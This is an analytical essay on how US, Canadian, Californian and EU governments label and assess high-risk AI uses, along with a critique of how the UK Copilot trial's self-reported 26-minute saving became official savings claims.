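Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for each high-impact use or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded. The Environmental Protection Agency changed a records-management system from high-impact to not high-impact. Energy did the same with its only two operational high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. VA answered the safeguard questions for 90 uses and moved four others from full use to pre-deployment or retirement, where the questions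 do not apply.

Most of these changes are easy to defend. A general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision, so Energy probably corrected an overcautious label. If VA really stopped using the four systems, it did what OMB requires. But an agency that wanted to escape the deadline would have made the same changes, and readers cannot tell the difference from the inventory.

Homeland Security posted its own update in July, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to the presumed-but-exempted category without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard answers it had already published. ICE moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard answers,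 all of which had read "in-progress". OMB allows the pilot exemption only for programmes of limited scale and duration, and ICE did not say whether it had scaled the tool back.

The department did explain one downgrade. It said that the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications, is in effect an advanced search function. Officers also use its facial recognition to detect fraud, so the use involves at least two of the fields presumed high-impact, but readers can at least dispute the reason the department gave. The department also raised one airport screening tool to high-impact and filled in its safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that studies technology policy, credited the department for revisiting its inventory at all. He also noted that "the file gets thinner" whenever the department decides a system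 is less risky than it first thought.

### An inspector general disagrees

Outsiders can rarely challenge a label because they do not know how staff use the system, but an inspector general can ask. In September 2026 SBA's inspector general published an advisory on a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the inspector general considered the tool high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

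The inspector general has the better case, at least on whether the pilot is presumed high-impact, because OMB's list includes detecting fraud against government services. SBA could still argue for an exemption because an investigator examines each flagged loan before anything happens to the borrower. But it would have to document the exemption, and it had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The pilot was also missing from SBA's inventory, so the public had no label to dispute.

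SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but that does not mean it now accepts the high-impact label for this tool. Even if it did, the tool would be exempt from the required safeguards while it remained a properly certified pilot.

### California's empty inventory

A broader definition does not solve the problem if agencies still apply it to themselves. California's 2023 law covers automated systems that state agencies use to "assist or replace" human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so it includes tools that only assist an official. Officials surveyed 204 agencies for the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). None of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

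CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news outlet, contrasted this result with two known cases. California used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend, and it had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. The corrections department and the unemployment agency had both replied to the survey.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial. The corrections department runs three of the six, including two tools that assess prisoners. The others are a fraud detector for unemployment claims and two products that the state university uses to monitor exams and detect AI-written work. According to the headline of KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), these included systems the state "failed to report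 last year".

One of them, the California Static Risk Assessment, is hard to miss under any definition. It uses age, gender and criminal record to score the risk that a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. People with the highest score, 5, cannot join the state's community reentry programmes and face the strictest parole supervision. The rule attaches these consequences directly to the score, so the score does more than inform an official.

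The checking method helps explain the first result. The California Department of Technology interviews agencies that report a high-risk system, so an agency that reports none does not face the same questions. In the second round, six more agencies reported high-risk systems, then withdrew those reports after reassessing the systems against the law's definition. The state's list of withdrawals names the agencies but not the systems.

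In its follow-up questions, the department asked whether an output fed an immediate decision or formed part of "a more comprehensive review process". A system used in a longer review still assists a decision, so under the law's wording the answer should not matter much. The question resembles the federal "principal basis" test and may have led some agencies to withdraw systems that the law covers.

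### Whether tools that only inform people should be exempt

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has made the most careful argument for exempting tools that support a human decision. In OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post, it complained that hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies were "overly cautious" in reading the high-impact standard. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo dated August 27, lists four uses that it considers generally not high-impact:

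- drafting job announcements and related material;
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, for example by screening résumés or summarising applications;
- checking files for completeness before a job offer;
- analysing completed hiring.

OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but agencies still have to make and document their own decisions.

OPM's test is what actually justifies the decision, not whether an official signed it. If an official reads the underlying application, evaluates it against the requirements and would reach the same result without the AI, the official's own review is the basis for the decision. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the record, OPM says the agency must treat the use as high-impact. OPM applies this test with particular care to rejections, where an official might simply repeat the AI's reasons.

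There are good reasons to apply the risk label narrowly. The full set of safeguards takes time, and a chief AI officer overseeing hundreds of document summarisers will have less attention for the system that scores prisoners. OPM also reminds agencies that the rules on veterans' preference, disability access, privacy and record-keeping apply whatever the label. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the guidance generally a positive step, but objected that a tool can have a significant effect on an outcome and still escape the label. He and OPM agree that the label does not prohibit the use of a tool.

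OPM's test depends on how officials behave, which the inventory does not record. An agency can describe a thorough review in its documentation while its staff spend 20 seconds on each file. The test can also conflict with the reasons agencies give for buying AI. Das and colleagues quote a Justice Department entry that says "with limited staff, we use AI to summarize incoming public complaints". If staff read each complaint in full, the summary saves them little time. The more time an agency says a tool saves on decisions about individuals, the more closely an overseer should look at an exemption that relies on independent review.

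Triage tools, which select cases for attention, are harder to exempt on OPM's reasoning. The Social Security Administration has one model that picks out disability claims likely to succeed, so staff can decide them quickly, and two that flag claims with a high likelihood of error for closer review. Das and colleagues found that agencies had labelled almost half of the triage tools in the inventory high-impact. With the rest, a person still makes each final decision, but the tool has already influenced how that person looks at the case.

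Suppose the invented sorting tool sends 60% of handwritten applications for close examination but only 20% of typed ones, although the two groups are equally sound. Suppose staff refuse 20% of the applications they examine closely and 5% of those in the fast queue, because close examination turns up more missing papers. Staff will then refuse 14% of handwritten applications and 8% of typed ones. An official will have reviewed the full record for each refusal and could justify it without mentioning the AI, so every decision could pass OPM's test. Only a comparison of the two groups reveals the unfairness, and such comparisons are part of the testing and monitoring that the label triggers.

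OMB recognises this danger elsewhere in its memo, where its description of AI risk includes systems that "merely" inform a decision and systems that silently decline to act. But agencies choose the label using the narrower "principal basis" test, so an agency can acknowledge that a triage tool poses such a risk and still have no duty to report on its safeguards.

Independent review also needs enough reviewers. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture doubts there will be enough. Under OPM's test, an exempt tool should become high-impact once staff no longer have time to check its output. OMB has agencies report their exemptions again after a significant modification, which can include a change in the conditions of use. But the agency itself decides whether losing its reviewers counts as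 a significant modification.

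## Impact assessments written by the agency that runs the system

An agency must write an impact assessment before it uses a system it has labeled high-impact. The assessment can cover all seven items that OMB requires and still leave out facts an overseer would need.

| Item | What the agency must provide | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit | Metrics or a qualitative analysis, compared with the existing process | Any figures |
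| Data and model capability | A summary of the data behind the system, the process for collecting and preparing it, and any information in it about legally protected groups | An error rate |
| Potential impacts | Likely effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the planned safeguards | Evidence that the safeguards work |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and a procedure for reassessing after a significant modification | A maximum interval |
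| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | Indirect costs, such as staff time spent checking outputs |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | A reply to the comments |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the official who accepts the risk | The approval of anyone more senior |

The error rate is probably the most serious omission. OMB makes testing before launch a separate duty. If an agency cannot inspect a vendor's model, OMB tells it to query the model and observe the outputs, or to send the vendor test data and get the results. But OMB does not require the results to appear in the assessment. A careful office would include them anyway, since it can hardly judge the likely harm without knowing how often the system is wrong, but a hurried one could just describe the training data and list some safeguards.

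OMB also asks agencies to consider the effects of not using the AI. This is reasonable, because a disability agency with a two-year backlog harms people if it does nothing to reduce the wait. But the requirement also gives an office that wants the tool an easy way to argue for it in the assessment.

OMB sets no minimum rank for the official who signs an assessment. It tells agency heads to let trained officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level". Only the reviewer has to come from outside the development team. In the invented disability agency, the head of the programme office could therefore commission the sorting tool, supervise the writing of its assessment and sign it.

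### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire that produces a number. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is mandatory under the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. (The Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments.)

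A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

| Level | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
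| I | Little to no impact | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate impact | 26% to 50% |
| III | High impact | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high impact | 76% to 100% |

Suppose a Canadian department ran the sorting tool and gave it 12 of 22 points for the project, 9 of 17 for the system, 8 of 15 for the algorithm, 4 of 8 for the type of decision, 27 of 52 for impact and 28 of 55 for data. These add up to a raw score of 88. The department also earns 60 safeguard points, which is 78% of the maximum and just too few for the deduction. The table shows how two small changes would affect the level.

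| Version | Raw score | Safeguard points | Final score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 88 | 60 | 88 | 52.1% | III |
| Four impact answers, each one point lower | 84 | 60 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| Original answers plus two safeguard points | 88 | 62 | 74.8 | 44.3% | II |

The one-point steps are an assumption, because the Secretariat's page gives the maximum for each area but not the value of each answer. They are small compared with the 2.6 points that each of the 20 impact questions is worth on average. They are also easy to justify, because the questions require judgment about such things as people's economic interests, how long an effect lasts and whether it is reversible. An official who pictures the typical applicant waiting three extra weeks will choose lower answers than one who pictures an applicant losing a home during the wait, though both are answering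 honestly.

The system in the example starts close to a boundary, and most systems will not. A system with a raw score of 107, in the middle of Level III, would have to lose more than 20 points to reach Level II, which is more than the deduction alone would remove. But the full deduction applies as soon as the department reaches 62 safeguard points, and none of it applies at 61, so that one point moves any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

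The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for safeguard questions, because a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it can make a tool look safer than it is. If a vendor will not say how it gathered its training data, for example, the department selects the answer that adds the least to the tool's risk score.

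The level determines what the department has to do next, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage Employment Insurance work gave it 30 points and Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to the public. A tool that IRCC (2023), the immigration department, assessed at 52 points reached Level II. The department had to consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a plain-language summary. (Both departments used older versions of the questionnaire, so the scores do not convert directly to the current scale. Neither qualified for the deduction.)

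Canadian departments rate themselves just as US agencies do, but they have to publish the results. They complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers fit the system they built. They must also be ready to supply documentary evidence on request. An applicants' group that thinks a three-week delay is serious can find the published answer it disputes and work out whether a different one would change the impact level. Outsiders can't do this with an assessment that a US agency doesn't publish.

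### The EU's assessment of fundamental rights

The EU has a similar legal requirement, but it does not apply yet. Article 27 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how most high-risk AI systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The list does not include expected benefits, so an agency cannot meet the requirement by predicting efficiency gains.

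According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment guide*, which predates this year's amendments, an agency must notify the national market surveillance authority when it finishes an assessment. The authority supervises compliance with the Act and does not run the system. A US agency has to hand over its assessment only if OMB asks.

The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, the original date for high-risk systems in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on July 8, 2026, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits. Some agencies may have until August 2, 2030, the date given for public authorities in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of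 the proposal. That date probably matters most for systems already in use.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) reports that the assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still worries that the final text lets agencies refer to the data protection assessments they already write under EU privacy law. Agencies that rely on those too heavily may consider only data protection risks. An agency could then establish that it handles applicants' data lawfully without noticing that the sorting tool sends handwritten applications to the slow queue.

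### What US agencies reported about their systems

Since US agencies do not have to publish their assessments, the best public evidence is their answers about safeguards in the 2025 inventory. Das and colleagues examined these answers for the roughly 227 high-impact uses in full operation. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of these uses, or 44.9%.

VA left 94 of the 102 blank answers. These probably covered every high-impact system it had in full use, because in April it completed the answers for 90 uses and moved four others out of full use. If so, the other agencies left only eight of about 133 answers blank. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how the typical agency behaves, but VA's blanks still matter because its systems include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, where the possible harm is easy to imagine and important to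 describe.

Reports on staff training were worse. Agencies reported established training for the operators of only 18.1% of these systems, and most of those systems belonged to Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The Justice Department described training as in progress for every one of its systems, and VA left every answer blank. Excluding VA, the share is still only about 31%. None of the agencies that reported training said what they taught operators about interpreting or overriding the AI.

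Many answers on potential impacts also have little content. The Justice Department wrote for many systems that the person in charge "relied on DOJ AI governance practices to evaluate impacts and risks". A reader learns that somebody followed a procedure, but not what harm they found. In other answers, agencies assigned the problem to staff, for example by sending errors to a "manual resolution queue", without explaining how staff would recognise an error.

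Some agencies did name specific harms. In the entry for its Passenger Security Assessment Model, Homeland Security acknowledged false positives, false negatives and a risk that bias would single out certain types of travellers. It did not say who reviews a flagged traveller or how anyone would notice a missed threat. The entry is still one of the more useful answers, because an auditor could use it to request error rates by type of traveller.

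An agency can also withdraw a useful answer. ICE used a system called Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely a noncitizen living in the community during immigration proceedings was to abscond. In its 2024 inventory entry, ICE named two problems, false positives and bias, and said it addressed them through error analysis and monitoring. A year later, the entry mentioned only false positives and no longer listed country of origin among the score's demographic features. ICE had also changed its answer on appeals, from saying that a process was established to saying that the law precluded one. It did not explain these changes, so it is unclear whether the model changed or only its description.

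Agencies had to report on impact assessments for 26 systems in both 2024 and 2025. They answered in both years for 17 of the systems. For the other nine, they answered in 2024 but left the question blank in 2025.

### The April 2026 deadline

OMB told agencies to update their inventories to reflect the April 3 deadline for safeguards, and FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had complied, at least on paper, but several large agencies had published nothing.

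| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| VA | Answered all nine safeguard questions for 90 uses |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not complete |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot and gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
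| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one high-impact use in operation |
| General Services Administration | Had stopped no uses, but its inventory did not give risk levels |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had not posted updated inventories |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and SBA reported no high-impact uses, so the deadline did not affect them.

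Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, as OMB requires, but did not name them. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency published inventories showing that they had not finished the safeguards, which at least gave overseers something to ask about. FedScoop mentions no penalty for them or for the agencies that published nothing.

Homeland Security had a partial excuse, because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days, after a 43-day shutdown the previous autumn. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this, saying "people knew this deadline was coming up". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the Biden administration had set similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had really had two years to prepare.

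Homeland Security filled in most of the missing safeguard answers in its July update. FedScoop found that the department had also retired four uses, besides the systems it relabelled or moved back to pilot status. Two were high-impact ICE tools, Hurricane Score and a résumé screener. The others were a Coast Guard camera system for spotting people in distress in the water and a coding tool. The department did not publicly explain the retirements, which may have been for safety or budget reasons or because the tools did not work. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended.

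According to FedScoop, ICE began using the résumé screener in January 2026 to have OpenAI's GPT-4 score job candidates, while the testing, impact assessment and independent review were still in progress. ICE had retired it by July. Any candidates scored in between went through a high-impact system that nobody had finished assessing.

The update also revealed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. In the January inventory, ICE had listed the tool as not yet deployed, which exempted it from the safeguard questions and hid its risks as effectively as a lower risk label would have. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the safeguards, but he objected that ICE had used the tool for a year before reporting its use in the inventory.

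### Mobile Fortify

ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* of January 2026 is the clearest public record of an agency using a system before assessing it. The app sends images of a person's face, fingerprints or identity documents to Customs and Border Protection, which runs them through government matching systems and returns possible matches with biographical details. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the databases behind the app held more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents had used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

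ICE dated the app's operational use from May 20, 2025. Eight months later, it reported the state of the safeguards as follows:

- testing before deployment, the impact assessment and the independent review were in progress;
- monitoring, the fail-safe, the appeal process and consultation with users were in progress;
- the answer on operator training was also "in progress", but its text was about monitoring protocols, probably a copying error;
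- the potential impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".

ICE could no longer complete "pre-deployment" testing of an app that its officers were already using on the street. The answer on potential impacts is almost identical to the one for the résumé screener, so it was probably a stock sentence. In the benefits field, however, ICE wrote that the AI "increases the speed and efficiency of identifying individuals". An agency that has not finished testing an app may know that it is fast but cannot know how often it identifies the wrong person.

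OMB's memo of April 3, 2025 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case". It also gave them 365 days to document the safeguards, and ICE might cite that period in its defense, since it launched the app less than seven weeks into it. The sensible reading is that the year was for systems already running and for paperwork, and that a new system needed its assessment first. But OMB did not spell this out, and an agency in a hurry could read the year as a grace period for everything.

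Responsibility for the app is also divided. ICE wrote that it does not own the matching models and did not train, test or evaluate them, and it referred readers to Customs and Border Protection's separate entry. That reasonably answers a question about training data, but it is a poor reason to delay an assessment. The component that owns and runs the models cannot know how ICE officers will use a match, and OMB's provision for testing a model from the outside covers this situation. ICE could have tested the app on photographs of people whose identities it already knew and counted the errors.

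The privacy review was also preliminary. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* describes a Privacy Threshold Analysis, the short review Homeland Security uses to decide whether a new system needs a full privacy impact assessment.

FedScoop did not include Mobile Fortify among the uses it reported as retired, relabelled or deleted in July, so ICE has probably kept using it and at least begun to fill in the answers. Even complete answers would not establish what happened to the people officers scanned in the first eight months.

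### The value of a self-written assessment

Anex-Ries warned that filling in the answers "shouldn't be a box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy". His concern is understandable, since VA left every answer blank in January and then produced 810 by mid-April, nine for each of 90 systems. An office that quickly assesses a tool it already uses and wants to keep is unlikely to conclude that the tool should be retired.

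Still, even if nobody independent has checked it, a completed assessment has a date and a signature, which an inventory entry lacks. VA's press secretary told Military Times that the department requires an assessment and a risk mitigation plan for every high-impact system before staff start using it. If VA followed that rule, the documents already existed in January, and its blank answers were a reporting failure. If it did not, it wrote them after staff had started using the systems. Readers of the inventory cannot tell which happened, but an inspector general could by comparing the signature dates with the launch dates.

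GAO officials told Military Times, "Show me, don't just tell me." They want a paper trail that an independent third party can follow. An agency's assessment of its own system can serve this purpose even if it isn't impartial, as long as its claims are specific enough to test and it identifies who made them.

Some of those claims will also go against the agency's interest, and these deserve more trust than the rest because no agency would invent them to make its tool look good. For example, ICE conceded in the Hurricane Score entry that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient supervision of an individual. If the agency admitted in its assessment of the sorting tool that the vendor had never tested it on handwritten forms, a legislator could rely on that admission without an audit, but would need an audit to rely on a statement in the same document that the tool treats all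 applicants equally.

The duty to write an assessment may also change what agencies do. Labor says it stopped using systems that it could not bring into compliance. The evidence is weak, because it is Labor's own account and FedScoop could not examine the discontinued systems. Still, the requirement is useful if it leads an agency to drop even a few untested tools.

For checking an agency's claims about benefits, the most valuable part of an assessment is the comparison with the existing process, provided the agency makes it before launch. VA reports 98.12% accuracy for a tool that pre-fills forms on veterans' toxic exposure. To judge that number, an auditor would need to know what VA counted as an error and how often staff made errors before they had the tool. If VA recorded both in advance, the auditor could repeat the measurement. If it wrote only a qualitative analysis, as OMB allows,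 the auditor would have to reconstruct the old error rate from whatever files remain, after staff had changed how they work.

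## How minutes saved in a survey become a savings figure

An agency that never measured its old way of working can still ask staff how much time a new tool saves them. The UK government did this in late 2024, when it gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. Staff reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Ministers, Microsoft and official guidance have since repeated the figure, often without mentioning that it came from a survey.

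### The question behind the 26 minutes

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which leads digital work across the UK government, ran the trial and wrote the official report on it, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Towards the end of the three-month trial, GDS asked users to estimate how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour". GDS replaced each range with its midpoint, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes. The survey had 7,115 responses. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

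Counting the top range as 60 minutes was cautious, since some of those people may have saved much more. But GDS describes no timed tasks and no control group of comparable staff without Copilot, so the average depends on what users remembered or guessed. GDS advised reading such self-reported savings alongside other research on their value.

GDS then calculated that 26 minutes a day would come to 13 days over a full working year. The press release, the UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, turned this into "nearly 2 weeks" and added that it was like giving 1,130 people a full year back. Microsoft later used the same number. Neither published the calculation, but this one reproduces it:

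- 20,000 people × 13 days = 260,000 days
- 260,000 days ÷ 230 working days in a year = 1,130 people

The 230 is an inference, but it is roughly what remains of a year after weekends, public holidays and annual leave.

This calculation gives all 20,000 licence holders the average saving of the people who answered the survey. Only about 80% of licence holders used Copilot in a given month, while 98% of the respondents had used it. If the licence holders who didn't use it saved nothing, the total falls to the equivalent of roughly 900 people. If only the respondents saved time, it falls to about 400, but that is surely too low, because many people who didn't answer the survey were using the tool.

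Reported savings also varied by job. A Microsoft chart shows savings of more than 35 minutes a day for project delivery staff and 11 for tax workers, although GDS called the savings "broadly consistent" across professions. A tax office that used the 26-minute average in its budget would expect more than twice the savings that tax workers reported.

### How "reported" became "saved"

The wording varies within the trial report. In the conclusions, GDS wrote that users "reported" saving an average of 26 minutes, but in the executive summary it wrote that participants "saved" that time. The press release mentioned self-reporting only in its notes to editors. On the same day, the government told MPs in a written statement published by the UK Parliament, *AI in Government* (2025), that the experiment had used "a robust methodology". Computer Weekly also presented the saving as fact in its headline,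 *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work*, but wrote beneath it that users "claimed" the saving.

Microsoft's account for business leaders acknowledged that the time savings were self-reported, but still concluded that AI "can deliver measurable ROI, fast" (ROI is return on investment). GDS had measured neither the return nor the investment, since it put no monetary value on the minutes saved and gave no licence cost. Its evidence on value for money was that 85% of users, who don't pay for Copilot themselves, thought it was good value for their organisation. According to Microsoft, nine of the 12 organisations kept their licences, and the government has since expanded to 31,000 licences.

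In April 2026 the UK government included the figure in its *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), its guidance for officials who write business cases. The passage on the trial states that staff "saved an average of 26 minutes per day" and repeats the 1,130 figure, but does not mention that staff estimated the saving themselves. A department can therefore cite the trial when it asks for money to buy AI. The guidance does tell departments to test their assumptions, for example by modelling both a 15% and a 30% cut in the time a task takes.

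Some claims don't include a rate of time saved per user. In June 2026 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said an AI rollout would save "thousands of days" of staff time at the Ministry of Justice, as Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) reported. At the trial's rate, 300 users would save 3,900 days a year, so the phrase could describe a small rollout that matched the trial or a large one that fell well short of it.

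### The £45 billion beside it

The press release presented the Copilot trial as part of a "push to save £45 billion". That figure is older than the trial results and comes from a separate analysis. It appeared in January 2025 in the UK government's *State of digital government review*, as an estimate of the yearly "savings and productivity benefits" that the public sector could gain from "full potential digitisation". Ministers later divided it into £36 billion from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. (The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

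Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a letter in which a minister explained the method to a parliamentary committee. Officials took an internal analysis of central government, the health service and the police and scaled it up to the whole public sector. The £36 billion figure was the low end of a range that went up to £72 billion, and the minister gave no date for the savings. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess".

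It is also unclear how much of the £45 billion is cashable, meaning that departments could actually spend less. In a written answer, the government said it expected a "sizable proportion" to be cashable but gave no percentage (UK Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, did not include the £45 billion in its 2025 Spending Review. When asked why, a Treasury minister called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits (UK Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025).

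Copilot could supply only a small part of the £45 billion, even if the survey was exactly right. The benefits framework equates £1.1 billion with 5.3% of civil service salaries, which implies a salary bill of about £21 billion. *Digital transformation in government* (2023), by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, puts the civil service at over half a million people, so the average salary is around £41,500. If every civil servant saved 13 days a year, the time would be worth about £1.2 billion, less than 3% of the total.

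HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) has since reported the savings that departments believe they have achieved. They total £9.2 billion for the year, of which departments put £366 million, or 4%, under technology and digital transformation. AI can account for only some of the £366 million, because the category also covers switching off old IT systems. But departments may have counted other digital savings under headings such as service redesign. The £45 billion figure has no deadline, so small early savings don't prove it wrong.

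The Treasury's figures are stricter than a survey, because departments must subtract their costs and compare the result with a documented baseline. But departments supplied the data, and the National Audit Office did not audit it. In *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026), the Institute for Government asked the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government had.

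### From minutes to money

The minutes are only one of the numbers needed for a savings claim. The full calculation is:

net benefit = users × share active × minutes saved per day ÷ 60 × working days × hourly cost × share of freed time put to valued work − (licences + training + checking)

The government in effect set both shares to 100% to reach 1,130 people. GDS had no basis for the second share, because "it was not possible to identify how time saved was spent". The government's headline also left out the costs.

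The following inputs for a worked example come from the UK sources where possible:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | The trial |
| Share active | 80% | The trial's usage data |
| Minutes saved per active user per day | 26 | The survey |
| Working days | 230 | The calculation behind the 1,130 |
| Hourly cost | £24 | A salary of £41,500 over about 1,700 hours |
| Licences | £300 per user per year | Assumption |
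| Training | Five hours per user | Assumption |

On these inputs, users save about 1.6 million hours a year, worth £38.3 million. The two versions below differ only in how staff use the freed time and how long they spend checking Copilot's output, not counting any checking time they already subtracted when they answered the survey.

| | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of freed time put to valued work | 75% | 25% |
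| Checking per active user per day | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Value of the freed time | £28.7m | £9.6m |
| Cost of checking | £2.9m | £7.4m |
| Licences | £6.0m | £6.0m |
| Training | £2.4m | £2.4m |
| Net benefit | £17.4m | −£6.2m |

The same survey result is therefore compatible with either a sizeable gain or a loss. How staff use the freed time accounts for £19.1 million of the £23.6 million difference, and checking accounts for the rest. With two minutes of checking, the tool breaks even if staff spend about 30% of the freed time on valued work. A more expensive licence would raise that threshold.

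The benefits framework also tells officials to value saved time at average salaries, but it equates £5.2 billion of potential productivity gains with 5.2 million working hours, or £1,000 an hour. The hours are probably weekly, which would give about £22 an hour. GDS estimated the £5.2 billion by having a language model score how far AI could assist with or take over the tasks in 200,000 civil service job descriptions, so nobody had saved any of those hours yet.

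Actual costs may be hard to find, although a single department should know what it pays for Copilot. In the UK Parliament's *Rewiring the state*, a committee of MPs put public spending on digital technology at over £26 billion a year, and one witness told them that this spending was "not particularly comprehensively mapped". The committee's news page, the UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), reported the government's reply that its financial systems do not allow it to publish yearly figures by department.

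### Where the errors come in

The 26-minute figure may depend on who was in the trial. GDS spread the licences across departments in line with their staffing, but did not explain how each department chose individuals. If departments gave licences to people who asked for them, the users were probably keener to use AI than their colleagues. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) cites a survey in which 30% of 1,265 civil servants said they used AI at work. Some of the others may not have had a suitable tool, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the trial's 80%. Even so, a department that buys Copilot for everyone should probably plan for a lower share of staff to use it, especially as GDS found that adoption took substantial effort and training.

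Non-response probably inflates the average further. Among respondents, 39% used Copilot several times a day and another 43% at least several times a week, but GDS's usage data counted anyone with a single interaction in 30 days as active. Some of the majority who did not respond were therefore probably light users with little time saved to report, and removing the inactive fifth does not correct for them.

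Users also had to estimate how long a week's emails and documents would have taken without Copilot, and people are poor judges of time they did not spend. A draft that appeared in seconds is easier to remember than one that needed rewriting. Users also had a reason to give generous estimates, because they knew their access would end with the trial and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

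An established user might save more than 26 minutes, because some licences arrived a month late, Christmas disrupted the final month, and many users were still learning. But the novelty can also fade. Before the trial ended, use of Copilot in Word had fallen by 5% from its peak, and use in Outlook had fallen by 10%. Users reported the largest saving on drafting documents, which people mostly do in Word.

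Correcting the output takes time that the survey may have missed. GDS concluded that human oversight was needed "at all times", and staff in its focus groups doubted Copilot's accuracy on complex data and sensitive personnel matters. A careful respondent would have subtracted their own time spent checking, but could not have subtracted the time colleagues spent on the output. If an official uses Copilot to write a longer briefing in half the time, the extra time its five readers need offsets part of the saving.

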